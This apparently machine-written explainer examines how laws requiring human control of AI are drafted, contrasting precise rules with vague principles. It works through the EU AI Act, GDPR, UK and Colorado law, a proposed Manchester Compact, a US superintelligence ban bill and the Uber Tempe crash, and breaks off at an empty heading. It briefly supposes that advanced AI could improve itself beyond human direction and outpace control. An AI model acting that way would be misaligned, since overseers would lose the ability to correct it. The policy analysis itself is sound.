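# Rules or principles: how requirements for human control of AI should be written

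## What is the difference between a rule and a principle of human control?

A human control requirement is a legal or quasi-legal demand that people direct or supervise an AI system, or be able to stop or overrule it. In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) find references to human oversight in the European Union's AI Act, the risk management framework of the US standards agency NIST, and the AI principles of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. They worry that such texts will put vague or inconsistent ideas of oversight into law.

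A requirement for human control of AI can be a precise instruction that an inspector can check or a general demand that somebody has to interpret case by case. Lawyers call the first a rule and the second a principle or a standard. They have long argued about which form to use, mostly in areas unrelated to AI, such as speed limits, tax and the sale of securities.

Suppose a welfare agency runs an AI tool that reads benefit claims and recommends which ones to refuse. The tool recommends refusal 50,000 times a year, and 2% of those recommendations are wrong. If nobody corrects them, 1,000 people a year lose money they are legally entitled to. Parliament then passes a one-sentence law requiring a human to control these decisions. The agency's managers would still not know which person must do what, at what point in the process, or how anyone could tell afterwards whether the control had worked.

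### What counts as control

People who work on automation often distinguish between a person in the loop, whose input the process needs in order to finish, and a person on the loop, who watches the system run by itself and can step in. At the agency, an official who must approve each refusal before the letter goes out is in the loop, while a supervisor who watches the letters go out automatically and can halt the batch is on the loop. Aircraft autopilots and medical infusion pumps also have a person on the loop, who monitors the machine while it runs within fixed limits, such as an altitude or a dose range.

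Neither phrase guarantees much human control. Some automated systems include a human only "to check a box", as Manheim and Homewood put it, and the builders never meant that person's judgement to change the result.

Manheim and Homewood also distinguish control, which happens before or during a system's operation and aims to prevent failures, from oversight, which happens afterwards or at the level of policy and governance and aims to detect failures, repair them or give people a reason to avoid the next one. An official who checks a claimant's file before the refusal goes out exercises control, while an auditor who samples last year's refusals and orders back payments exercises oversight, by which time a claimant may have lost a flat. The classification also depends on where one draws the system's boundary. A manager can describe a production line with a human quality inspector as an automated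 line plus separate oversight, or as a single system with a person in the loop. Regulatory texts often use the two words interchangeably, so a reader has to look at what the person does and when.

A trained person can be in the loop and still control nothing that matters. The phrase "meaningful human control", which came out of the political debate on autonomous weapons, is an attempt to name what is missing. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) turns the phrase into two conditions. It argues partly from the example of an operator who pushes a button by reflex whenever a light goes on. The operator helps cause what happens, but lacks the information or options that would make pushing the button a decision.

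Their first condition, tracking, requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts around it. Whether it does depends on how it would behave if things were different. In their example, an image classifier learned to tell wolves from huskies and seemed never to make a mistake. But most of the wolf photographs had snow in the background, and the classifier was detecting the snow, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf. The benefits tool fails in the same way if it refuses claims because a form lacks a page, when the legislators wanted to refuse only people who have enough income. The two reasons may usually lead to the same decision, but the tool would wrongly refuse an eligible claimant whose page got lost in the post.

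The second condition, tracing, is that an outcome can always be followed back to at least one human along the chain of design and operation. The idea comes from cases like the drunk driver, who cannot drive safely at the moment of the crash but is responsible because of the earlier decision to drink. Responsibility for a wrong refusal might lie with the official who signed it, or with the manager who bought the tool and never checked whether staff could overrule it. On this account, operators have a duty to find out beforehand whether the system will let them do what they ought to do, and designers have a duty not to make that check impossible.

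On this account, the reasons that the system tracks need not be the operator's, but can be a programmer's or a legislator's. So a tool could in principle be under meaningful human control even if no official reviews its individual outputs, and a tool could fall short even if an official signs every one. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also accept that people will disagree, on moral grounds, about whose reasons are relevant, and that someone will have to set a threshold of reliability for each purpose. Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, found an ambiguity in the framework and tried to resolve it so that designers could apply the framework. These difficulties don't make the two conditions wrong, but an inspector could not verify tracking with a simple measurement, and a statute that only demanded "meaningful human control" would be far from a rule.

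### Rules, principles and standards

Schauer (1991), in *Rules and the Rule of Law*, starts his account of rules from generalisations. A lawmaker who wants only responsible drivers on the road cannot test everyone's character, and so sets a minimum age of sixteen. The age limit is over-inclusive where it catches cases it should not, such as a fifteen-year-old who would drive carefully, and under-inclusive where it misses cases it should catch, such as a reckless forty-year-old.

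An age limit is a generalisation that gives the wrong answer in some cases. For Schauer, a generalisation becomes a rule when officials follow it even in those cases, and he then calls it "entrenched". If officials set it aside whenever following it would not serve its purpose, it is only a rule of thumb. The same words can therefore be a rule in one office and advice in another. Schauer also allows for an official between these two, who looks for the best decision in each case but counts the value of having a rule as one of the things to weigh.

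A rule can cover cases it shouldn't or miss cases it should cover. If a restaurant has a sign reading "No dogs allowed", admitting a guide dog narrows the rule, and turning away a bear extends it. Schauer observes that extending a rule seems the larger assertion of authority, though he warns that this depends on which official mistakes one minds more. If he is right, a regulator will find it easier to excuse an agency from a pointless check than to penalise it for a harmful practice that the rule's drafters forgot.

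His other example is a police officer. An officer told to ticket everyone driving above fifty-five miles per hour only has to establish how fast a car was going, while one told to "ensure safe driving" has to decide what safe driving is. Lawyers usually call the second task discretion, or applying a standard. Schauer insists that the two instructions lie on a continuum, and Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *From Principles to Rules*, take the same view of regulation for the most capable AI systems. Their continuum runs from a demand that such systems "should be safe and secure" to a demand that developers test for dangerous capabilities under a named protocol. They argue that the right point on it can differ between requirements and change over time.

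The legal economist Louis Kaplow distinguishes rules from standards by when they get their content. In *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992), a rule gets its content before people act, and a standard gets it afterwards, when a court or agency applies it to what they did. Rules typically cost more to write, and standards typically cost more to interpret and apply. A later encyclopedia entry, *General Characteristics of Rules* (Kaplow, 2012), separates this timing from the amount of detail in a law. A rule can be crude, and a standard can become very detailed once courts have decided enough cases. Suppose the benefits law requires "effective" oversight, and tribunals spend ten years deciding what that involves. The word may then have as many sub-conditions as any rulebook, but the managers who set up the review system in the first year had none of them to work from.

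A rule sets out in advance what is required, so an inspector can check compliance with little judgement. A principle states a requirement in general terms, and whoever applies it works out what it means in each case. American jurists tend to call a principle in this sense a standard.

"Principle" and "standard" both have other uses that cause confusion. *How to Do Things with Standards* discusses the distinction drawn by the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who used "principle" for norms that guide a decision without necessarily settling it. His principles lie deep in the spirit of a legal system and are not the kind written in a regulator's handbook. "Standard" is more confusing, because a lawyer's standard is vague by definition, but engineers use the word for a technical document that is often extremely exact and may specify the thickness of a bolt. The EU's harmonised standards are technical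 documents of this kind, written by European standards bodies. The law presumes that a product which follows them meets the matching legal requirement.

### Precise, binding, or about results?

Arguments about rules and principles often conflate how precise a requirement is, whether it fixes the means or the end, and whether it binds anyone. These features vary independently. *Forms and Paradoxes of Principles Based Regulation* (Black, 2008), a study of the Financial Services Authority (FSA), then the UK's main financial regulator, provides concepts for telling them apart.

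Black treats precision as one part of a rule's structure, along with its complexity and its clarity to the people who read it. She gives the example of how quickly a broker must carry out customers' orders. A bright-line rule might require the firm to execute every order of under 10,000 securities within one business day. This is easy to check, but a firm could easily get round it by bundling small orders together until they pass the threshold. Black calls this creative compliance, which means meeting the letter of a requirement while defeating its purpose. A principle might tell the firm to pay due regard to its customers' interests and treat them fairly, which is harder to dodge. A third version keeps the one-day limit but defines "customer" and "order" and lists the circumstances in which the firm may take longer. It can fit its purpose better than the bright-line rule, but it is harder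 to apply and the list will have gaps.

Black argues that the most detailed version need not be the most certain. Past some point, adding detail creates more gaps and internal inconsistencies, and people become less sure how the text applies to them. Certainty depends on whether the regulator, the firm and any tribunal share an understanding of the words. An agency and its inspector who have dealt with each other for years, for example, may both know what "effective" means.

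Binding force depends on a text's legal status. A text can bind, serve as evidence of a breach, merely guide, or provide a safe harbour, which protects those who follow it from penalty. Principles can be binding, although people tend to assume that rules are hard law and principles soft. For example, traders in Citigroup's London office sold €12.9 billion of European government bonds within seconds and then bought back €3.8 billion at lower prices. No specific rule forbade this, but the FSA fined the bank £4 million and made it give up £9.96 million in profits for breaching two broad principles, one on care and diligence and one on organisation and risk management. A precise text can also be non-binding, such as a staff manual that recommends five minutes per benefit claim with no sanction behind it.

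Whether a requirement specifies means or ends is separate from whether it is a rule or a principle. A requirement about results leaves the method open, but the result itself can be precise or vague. The most common mistake here is to assume that it must be vague. Black points out that targets are outcomes, and that hospitals under numerical targets from central government have gamed them much as firms game detailed rules. The FSA also set an outcome when it told firms to act with integrity, which nobody can reduce to a number. At the benefits agency, "reviewers catch at least 90% of wrong refusals" is a rule and "reviewers prevent unjust refusals" is a principle, though both name a result and leave the method open. Requirements about means divide in the same way, so "five minutes per case" is a rule and "proper consideration of each case" is a principle.

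### Four ways to write the same sentence

The most useful classification of regulatory forms comes from *Conceptual Framework for Regulatory Design*, a chapter of the US National Academies' 2018 report *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries*. It covers only binding commands, so the forms don't differ in legal status. It classifies commands by whether they specify means or ends, and by whether they address one contributor to a problem (micro-level) or the problem as a whole (macro-level).

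Car regulation illustrates the second distinction. US regulators issue hundreds of safety standards for lights, brakes, stability and so on, each aimed at one factor in crashes. For fuel economy, they set an average that a manufacturer's whole fleet must reach and let the manufacturer decide how to balance weight, engines and the mix of models. Combining the two distinctions gives four forms of requirement, and "a human must control these decisions" can be written in each form.

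| Form | Common label | Safety example from the National Academies | The invented benefits law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Micro-means | Prescriptive | Install a particular type of valve | A named official spends five minutes on each case and records reasons |
| Micro-ends | Outcome-based or performance-based | Limit sulphur dioxide emissions to a certain level | Reviewers catch at least 90% of wrong refusals |
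| Macro-means | Management-based | Establish and carry out a safety management programme | The agency analyses, tests and documents its own review system |
| Macro-ends | General duty | Keep the workplace free from recognised hazards | Oversight must be effective |

Writers use the labels in the second column loosely. The National Academies' map of common terms lists "performance-based" under both micro-ends and macro-means, and "outcome-based" under macro-ends. In its plain sense, outcome-based regulation sets the result people must reach and leaves the means open.

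The prescriptive version creates a predictable workload. Five minutes on each of 50,000 cases comes to about 4,170 hours a year, or roughly two and a half full-time posts. The five-minute requirement is also over- and under-inclusive in the way Schauer describes, because a claim from somebody who emigrated years ago may need thirty seconds and a disputed disability file may need an afternoon.

Under the outcome-based version, the agency may organise its reviewers however it likes, or give them better software, provided they catch 900 of the 1,000 errors. This standard also allows 100 wrong refusals a year, which a legislator might be reluctant to admit publicly.

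The management-based version requires the agency to find out where its own reviewers go wrong, plan a remedy, carry it out and keep records. Coglianese and Crum, in *Leashes, not guardrails*, recommend this form for AI in general. The National Academies note that it is still prescriptive. A firm can choose its safeguards but must do the analysis and planning, because the regulation dictates how it manages itself.

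"Oversight must be effective" fits the fourth box only loosely, because oversight is a means to correct decisions. A purer general duty would be that nobody may wrongly lose a benefit. In practice, though, the requirement would work like a general duty, because the agency gets no instructions in advance and its main incentive is to avoid liability or a penalty after something has gone wrong.

The four boxes do not sort requirements by precision. The fleet average for fuel economy is an exact number that addresses a whole problem, while "a suitable person reviews each case" addresses a single step but is so vague that it is hardly a rule. The wordings in the benefits example range from precise to vague partly because drafters tend to write them that way.

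Regulators and scholars have a standard complaint about each form, and the National Academies conclude that debates on regulation rely too heavily on simplistic lists of such complaints. The complaint about the five-minute rule is that officials can game it by waiting five minutes and then signing. The complaint about the 90% target is that nobody may be able to measure the result, since the errors reviewers miss can go unnoticed. The management duty is said to invite paper compliance, in which an agency keeps good records of a review system that catches very little. Critics say that "effective" is vague, which leaves the agency unsure what to do and makes enforcement expensive. They also say it is open to regulatory capture, the shaping of a requirement, or of its interpretation, to suit those it is meant to bind.

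## How precise are today's human control requirements?

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act combines a broad principle, a list of abilities and a hard rule. It covers high-risk AI systems, which include tools for employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, as well as AI inside products such as medical devices. The Act splits duties between a provider, who develops a system and puts it on the market or into service under its own name, and a deployer, who uses it. If a software company sells the invented benefits agency its claims-reading tool, the company is the provider and the agency is the deployer.

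### A principle, a list and a rule in one article

The opening paragraph of the European Commission's *Article 14*, in its current official wording, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them "effectively" while they are in use. How much oversight this requires depends almost entirely on the meaning of "effectively", because the paragraph sets no number of errors that an overseer must catch, no time limit and no share of cases to review.

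Two further paragraphs narrow the requirement a little. Oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from misuse that a provider could reasonably foresee. The measures must also be commensurate with the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. A court could rely on the stated aim to reject a review process that protects only the agency's budget, but it would still have to decide how much risk reduction is enough. In Kaplow's terms, the requirement is a standard, because most of its content will be decided when somebody applies it.

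The provider can build oversight measures into the system, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. Much of the "effective" oversight of a benefits tool might therefore consist of instructions in its manual.

The fourth paragraph is more specific. The provider must supply the system in such a way that the people who oversee it can:

- understand its capacities and limitations well enough to monitor it and notice anomalies;
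- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency of people to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse what it recommends;
- interrupt it with a stop button, or a similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

An inspector could check some of these much more easily than others. Anyone can test a stop button by pressing it. To find out whether the agency's officials interpret the tool's scores correctly, an inspector would have to test the officials, perhaps by slipping wrong recommendations into their queue. Awareness of automation bias is a state of mind, and an official can complete training on it and still approve everything. The list also applies only "as appropriate and proportionate", so a provider can argue that a given ability matters less for its product.

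The list supplies roughly the information and options that the button-pushing operator in Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's example lacked. The fourth paragraph requires the provider to make overriding possible, but it does not require anyone to override anything. If the agency's officials were able to reject all of the tool's 50,000 recommendations but rejected none, the software company may still have met all of that paragraph's requirements.

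The fifth paragraph is the hard rule, and it applies to remote biometric identification. This means recognising people, typically at a distance and without their active involvement, by comparing them with a database, as when a camera searches a crowd for known faces. The deployer may take no action or decision on the basis of a match unless at least two people have separately verified and confirmed it. An inspector could check this from a log by looking for two names and two times before each action. The number of people required is clear, but some vagueness remains, since both must have the "necessary" competence, training and authority, and the paragraph sets no minimum time for looking at the two faces.

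The two-person requirement does not apply to systems used for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. "Disproportionate" expresses a principle, but legislators rather than officers are meant to apply it. Once a country has legislated, its police know whether they need a second person to check. The exception does not cover a stadium owner, supposing the law allows a stadium to use the technology at all.

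Police who are exempt from the two-person rule still face other requirements. Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, when they search recorded footage for a suspect, they may not take a decision with an adverse legal effect "based solely" on the system's output. They also need authorisation from a judicial or administrative authority, beforehand or within 48 hours, unless they are making an initial identification of a potential suspect from objective and verifiable facts linked to the offence. The 48-hour deadline is precise, but the ban on relying "solely" on the output leaves unclear how much other evidence the police need.

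### What the deployer has to do

Article 26 requires the agency, as deployer, to use the tool according to its instructions, which is how the provider's oversight measures reach the people who make decisions. The agency must also assign oversight to people who have "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support".

This requirement is about means, but it is still vague. An inspector can easily check whether the agency has assigned anybody, but not whether that person has the "necessary" support. Article 26 expressly preserves the deployer's freedom to organise its own resources, and it sets no ratio of overseers to cases. Suppose the agency gives all 50,000 recommended refusals to one competent, well-trained full-time official with full authority to overrule the tool. That official would have about two minutes for each claim. Any objection would have to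 rest on the word "support", and the agency's lawyer would have plenty of room to dispute what that word requires.

Other duties in the article are much more precise. Deployers must keep the automatic logs under their control for at least six months. The drafters could be exact here because a record either exists or doesn't. If deployers have reason to think that using the system as instructed presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, they must inform the provider and the authorities without undue delay and suspend its use.

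The two articles also differ in who has to prove compliance, and the burden of proof is lighter for the part of human control that depends most on daily practice. Providers must satisfy Article 14 through a conformity assessment, which Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) defines as a process of demonstrating whether a system fulfils the requirements. Article 26 falls outside that process. The software company has to show that officials can oversee the tool, but the agency doesn't have to show in advance that they do. It has to cooperate if an authority asks.

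### What the Digital Omnibus changed

None of these oversight duties applied in December 2026, because the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation that entered into force on 27 July 2026, had postponed them. According to the National Law Review, the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, which include those used in employment, credit assessment and law enforcement, moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI inside products that EU safety law already covers, the new date is 2 August 2028. The law firm Freshfields links the delay to the fact that the harmonised standards providers need to demonstrate conformity were not going to be ready in time. It is hard to prove compliance with a vague duty that has no agreed technical interpretation, so the form of the requirement directly affected its timetable.

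The Omnibus did not change the wording of Article 14. The Commission's consolidated text labels every passage that the amendment added or altered, and *Article 14* has no such label. The consolidated version of Article 26 in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* also keeps the duty to assign competent people.

That wording may still come to apply to fewer systems. A new provision in the redline from Osborne Clarke allows limits on several of the Act's requirements, including Article 14, for AI in certain products where existing product law gives equal or better protection. The Commission must specify by 2 August 2027 which systems and requirements are affected, and the limits must not reduce the overall level of protection. A manufacturer of AI-equipped machinery might then have to provide human oversight under differently worded product law instead. The Act also exempts systems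 used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, which states have discussed in other forums.

### When is a decision automated?

Data protection law instead attaches consequences to the absence of human control. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Where an exception permits such a decision, the person generally has the right to obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the outcome.

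"Solely" reads like a rule, since either a person took part in the decision or nobody did, but it only marks a boundary and contains no instructions about control. If an official at the benefits agency signs each refusal, and the signature counts as taking part, the decision is no longer solely automated and the claimant loses the article's protection. An organisation therefore has a reason to add the smallest human contribution that counts. The EU's Court of Justice has already had to consider where automated decision-making begins, in its SCHUFA judgment on credit scores.

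People who advise public bodies read more into the word. *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report that the London Office of Technology and Innovation (LOTI) produced with the law firm Shoosmiths, explains that human review serves two purposes under the UK's version of the GDPR. It helps determine whether a decision is solely automated, and it is also something that data protection law can require. The report says the review must be more than a token gesture and should be "timely, meaningful, and competent". That is a sensible reading of what review is for, but it requires somebody to judge quality, which brings an apparently binary word much closer to a principle.

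Section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, fully in force since 5 February 2026, writes this reading into UK law by replacing the old Article 22. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it, so an official's signature alone no longer settles the question. Anyone assessing this must consider, among other things, how far the decision rests on profiling, the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics or behaviour.

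At the same time, Parliament relaxed the rules on when a human must take part. The special restrictions now mainly cover decisions that use sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity, which an organisation may fully automate only with explicit consent or on a legal basis tied to substantial public interest. It may fully automate most other significant decisions if it gives people information about the decision and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The UK text therefore sets a stricter test for what counts as human involvement than the word "solely" does alone, but requires that involvement in fewer cases.

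Ministers can make the Act more precise by issuing regulations, with Parliament's approval, that specify cases where there is or is not meaningful human involvement. They could decide, for example, that an official who sees only the tool's recommendation and never the claimant's file is not meaningfully involved. The principle would then become a rule for that case. *The UK DUA Act's Reform Pillars*, a guide by the law firm Kennedys, advises organisations to watch for such regulations, which is reasonable because the section does not otherwise define "meaningful".

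For the intelligence services, the same section uses a different test. Their decisions are "entirely automated" only if the process gives no opportunity for a human being to accept, reject or influence the decision. This test is more precise and much easier to check, but it is also much easier to satisfy. If the lone official with two minutes per claim approves every refusal without reading the file, there is a strong argument under the general test that the official's involvement is not meaningful. Under the intelligence services' test, the decision is not entirely automated, because the official had the opportunity to reject it.

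### Colorado's right to a human reviewer

Colorado's SB 26-189, signed on 14 May 2026, replaced the state's 2024 AI law before that law took effect. The new law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and covers automated tools in seven areas, including employment, housing, insurance, lending and essential government services. According to National Law Review's *Colorado's SB 26-189* (2026), people who suffer an adverse outcome, such as a denial or a material cut in benefits, may seek "meaningful human review" by a trained individual with actual authority to override the system.

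Colorado's law has a different trigger from the European one. As National Law Review's *Colorado’s New AI Act Targets Automated Decision-Making for Consequential Decisions* (2026) explains, the tool must "materially influence" the decision, meaning its output must be more than a minimal factor and must affect the outcome, for instance by scoring or ranking people. The law still covers a decision signed by a human if the score shaped the result. That removes much of the incentive to add a token official, but it creates a new dispute over what counts as material.

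The review also comes after the claimant has been refused, which makes it nearer to oversight than to control in Manheim and Homewood's vocabulary. If one in ten of the benefits agency's claimants asked for a review, and those wrongly refused asked at the same rate, 900 of the 1,000 wrong refusals would never reach a human reviewer. People with a good case probably ask more often, so the figure would be lower, but the people least able to write a letter would likely still be among those missed.

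Colorado has added some very exact rules to this principle. The deployer must send a plain-language explanation within 30 days of an adverse outcome and keep records for at least three years, and fines run up to $20,000 per violation. Legislators dropped the 2024 act's requirements for risk management programmes and impact assessments, replacing this management-based approach with notices that have deadlines and a right that the individual has to invoke.

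Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law. National Law Review's *Colorado Rewrites Its AI Law Before It Takes Effect* (2026) notes a conditional 60-day period for companies to correct violations. The attorney general scheduled a hearing on detailed regulations for 26 October 2026. Mills (2026) reported in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* that enforcement was on hold at that point, after the AI company xAI sued in April over the earlier law. In late 2026, businesses therefore had only the statute's outline and draft regulations to help them work out what "meaningful" review would involve.

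### The two ends of the debate on advanced AI

All these laws concern AI systems that affect people through particular decisions or products. Politicians have also begun to propose human control requirements for the most advanced AI, because they fear that nobody will be able to control it. Their proposals differ from one another much more than these laws do.

On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that "humans must always retain control over AI systems" (10 Downing Street, *We need to draw a line in the sand*). He is particularly worried about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems without human direction. Britain holds the G20 presidency in 2027 and wants members to sign a "Manchester Compact" on AI.

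The proposal is almost purely a principle. "Always" is absolute, but the sentence doesn't define "control" or identify who must do anything. Burnham's four guardrails add some detail. AI should do what people want, and people should be able to tell when it goes wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly, independent experts should be able to check their work, and the public should benefit. The ability to notice a failure and step in resembles the monitoring and stopping abilities in *Article 14*. The AI Security Institute, a British government body, is to publish details of proposed international standards for discussion, so the government evidently doesn't expect the principle to be enough on its own.

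Starting this way makes sense because states that disagree about technical detail can often agree on a sentence, and nobody yet knows how to write the detail. The institute told Burnham that there is "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques will be adequate for much more capable systems, The Straits Times reported in *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. A precise rule written now might require a technique that fails. The drawback is that a government could sign the compact and change nothing. It is also uncertain whether the United States would sign, because President Trump has dismissed the need for international guardrails, according to the Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026).

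Article 14 would do little about the danger that Burnham describes. The AI Act does not apply to research, testing or development on AI systems before they reach the market or go into service, and a model might help design its successor without ever being used outside the laboratory. The Act does have a separate chapter on general-purpose models.

A bill in the US Congress directly targets such laboratories. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar in September 2026, would permanently ban superintelligent AI, pause advanced AI development until a new federal department has written safety rules, and punish some violations with up to 20 years in prison. The bill has not become law and faces long odds in Congress, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

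Sanders and Casar have described the AI their bill would ban in two ways. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covers systems that "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or that somebody could easily modify to do so. Their press release, quoted in Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*, covers AI that "exceeds" human performance across most domains. Only the summary's wording would ban a model that equalled people at a broad range of tasks but beat them at few. Both versions also include systems capable of disempowering humanity.

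Besides that definition, the bill lists six "precursor" characteristics and forbids anyone to develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that displays even one of them. *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), an article in the libertarian magazine Reason, objects that this list would cover AI systems already in use. One listed trait is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. The sponsors' press release, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, describes today's models as able to automate research to build smarter AI. By the sponsors' own account, then, the leading laboratories' current products have a banned trait.

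In Schauer's terms, this is a charge of over-inclusiveness, and whether it succeeds depends on the bill's purpose. If the purpose is only to stop superintelligence, a list that includes present models covers far too much. But the sponsors also want to pause advanced AI development now, and Casar has said that the bill would "immediately halt" the capacity of AI to develop new AI in place of humans. Covering today's frontier models is a large part of that purpose.

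*Reason*'s other complaint, about vagueness, is harder to answer. The bill defines a precursor as any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence, which leaves room for long disputes about what qualifies. It sets no numerical threshold for "greatly accelerate." Recursive self-improvement, the process that Casar most wants to stop, appears once in the bill, without a definition. The penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones, so an engineer could face prison over a disputed reading of "greatly." A list of traits looks like a set of rules, but someone may still have to judge what each item means.

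Side by side, the texts differ in who has to prove something as much as in how precise they are.

| Text | Operative words | Form | Who must prove what |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 14(1) | "effectively overseen" | Principle | The provider, that the design allows effective oversight |
| AI Act, Article 14(4) | People are "enabled" to understand, override and stop the system | List of abilities, from checkable to vague | The provider, that overseers have these abilities where appropriate |
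| AI Act, Article 14(5) | "at least two natural persons" | Rule, with an exception that legislators control | The provider, that its measures ensure two separate confirmations of each match |
| AI Act, Article 26(2) | "necessary competence, training and authority" | Principle about means | The deployer, if an authority asks, that it assigned suitable people and supported them |
| GDPR, Article 22 | "solely" automated | Apparent rule that depends on a judgement | The organisation, that a person took a real part or that an exception applies |
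| UK Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | "no meaningful human involvement" | Principle that ministers can turn into rules | The organisation, that involvement was meaningful or that the safeguards are in place |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | "meaningful human review" | Principle, with precise deadlines around it | The attorney general, that a company broke the law; the company must keep the records |
| Manchester Compact (proposal) | "humans must always retain control" | Principle | Nobody yet |
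| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (bill) | Any one of six "precursor" traits | Prohibition by list, with vague items | Prosecutors, that the system has a trait and that the accused was at least reckless |

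## Can a precise rule be met without any real control?

Few human control requirements specify exactly who must do what. The AI Act's two-person check on biometric matches does, and regulators have good reasons to want more rules like it. The objection is that people can follow such a rule exactly without controlling anything. Cases from driving, health insurance and hiring show how far that is true.

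### What people gain from a precise rule

Managers know in advance what is required and can plan staffing before the first claim arrives. Claimants are treated somewhat more equally, because offices in different towns must do the same amount. An inspector can check a year of decisions from a log, which matters to a regulator with few staff. Liability is also clearer, because a missing second signature is a breach that can be shown without expert witnesses, and an agency that has both signatures has a defence.

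People less often discuss how a rule helps the reviewer, though this may matter most for human control. Reviewers are employees, and their employer usually bought the tool to save time or money. HEALTH CARE un-covered's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New* describes internal documents from naviHealth, a subsidiary of the American insurer UnitedHealth. The company's algorithm predicts how many days of care a patient should need. For 2023 the company set a target of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the predicted days, and staff who missed it risked discipline.

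Under a principle, an employee in that position would have to argue that the target had made their judgement less than "meaningful", and the manager could disagree. If the law instead said that nobody may end a patient's care without reading the treating doctor's notes, the employee could refuse to sign and cite the rule. But a rule protects employees only against what it forbids. One that requires five minutes of review would not help an official who has spent the five minutes, disagrees with the tool and is told to sign anyway.

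### The gaming argument

An inspector cannot see whether an official thought about a claim, so a precise rule has to require something visible that usually goes along with thinking, such as a person's presence, a signature or a number of minutes. The argument's first premise, that the rule uses an observable proxy, follows almost directly from the definition of a rule. The main exceptions are rules about the machine itself, such as a requirement for a stop button.

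The argument also assumes that people can produce the proxy without exercising the control. This is much easier with some proxies than with others. A signature takes a second, but a written reason that mentions a fact found only in the claimant's file takes nearly as long as reading the file, unless the official gets a language model to write it.

The last premise is that people under time or cost pressure benefit from producing the proxy alone. If all three premises hold, some organisations will produce only the proxy, and their records will look the same as those of an organisation that reviews every case carefully.

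A rule can miss its purpose even when people follow it in good faith. Coglianese and Crum give the example of a strict ban on AI developers using racial variables. A developer can obey the ban and still build a tool that discriminates, because the model may pick up the same pattern from zip codes that correlate with race.

### A person in the driver's seat

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car operated by Uber's self-driving division killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. According to the federal National Transportation Safety Board's accident report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the automated system detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. It classified her at different times as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicyclist, and never correctly predicted her path.

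A trained operator sat in the driver's seat to take over if the system failed. She was streaming a television show on her phone and spent nearly a third of the trip looking down towards it. She looked down about 6 seconds before the crash, looked up about 1 second before it, and began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit the pedestrian at 39 mph. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice the pedestrian and react, which would probably have been enough to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

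Arizona's 2015 executive order required only that someone, inside the car or elsewhere, direct the vehicle's movement if necessary. A second order, issued less than three weeks before the crash, added no safety-focused requirement for test cars with a person inside beyond following existing law. Uber met the state's requirements by having a person in the seat.

The company's own rules were far more precise. Operators had to keep their hands hovering over the wheel and a foot above the brake, and anyone caught using a phone could lose their job. A camera filmed the operator throughout, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings, and usually only after someone reported a possible violation. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber still identified 18 operators who had broken the phone ban and dismissed nine of them. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed this operator's videos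 before the crash. She had driven the route 73 times in autonomous mode and had received a performance reward.

The operator met the presence requirement and broke the phone rule. Only meeting the presence requirement could count as creative compliance, and it is doubtful that anybody set out to defeat that requirement. The NTSB blames automation complacency, the drop in monitoring that comes from working with a system that seldom fails. The research it reviews finds that people are worse at detecting failures when failures are rare. This weakens the third premise in a way that is awkward for defenders of rules, because a proxy can lose its connection to control when the job is dull, even if there is no reward for cheating.

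Cost pressure played a part elsewhere. About five months before the crash, Uber went from two people per car to one, which let it run more test vehicles. It had also come to rely on the remaining person in place of other safeguards. Its system would not brake hard just to soften an unavoidable crash, and left that to the operator. The car's factory-fitted emergency braking switched off whenever Uber's system was driving, because the two could interfere. Volvo, the manufacturer, later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement. The factory-fitted braking avoided the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

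### A doctor's signature

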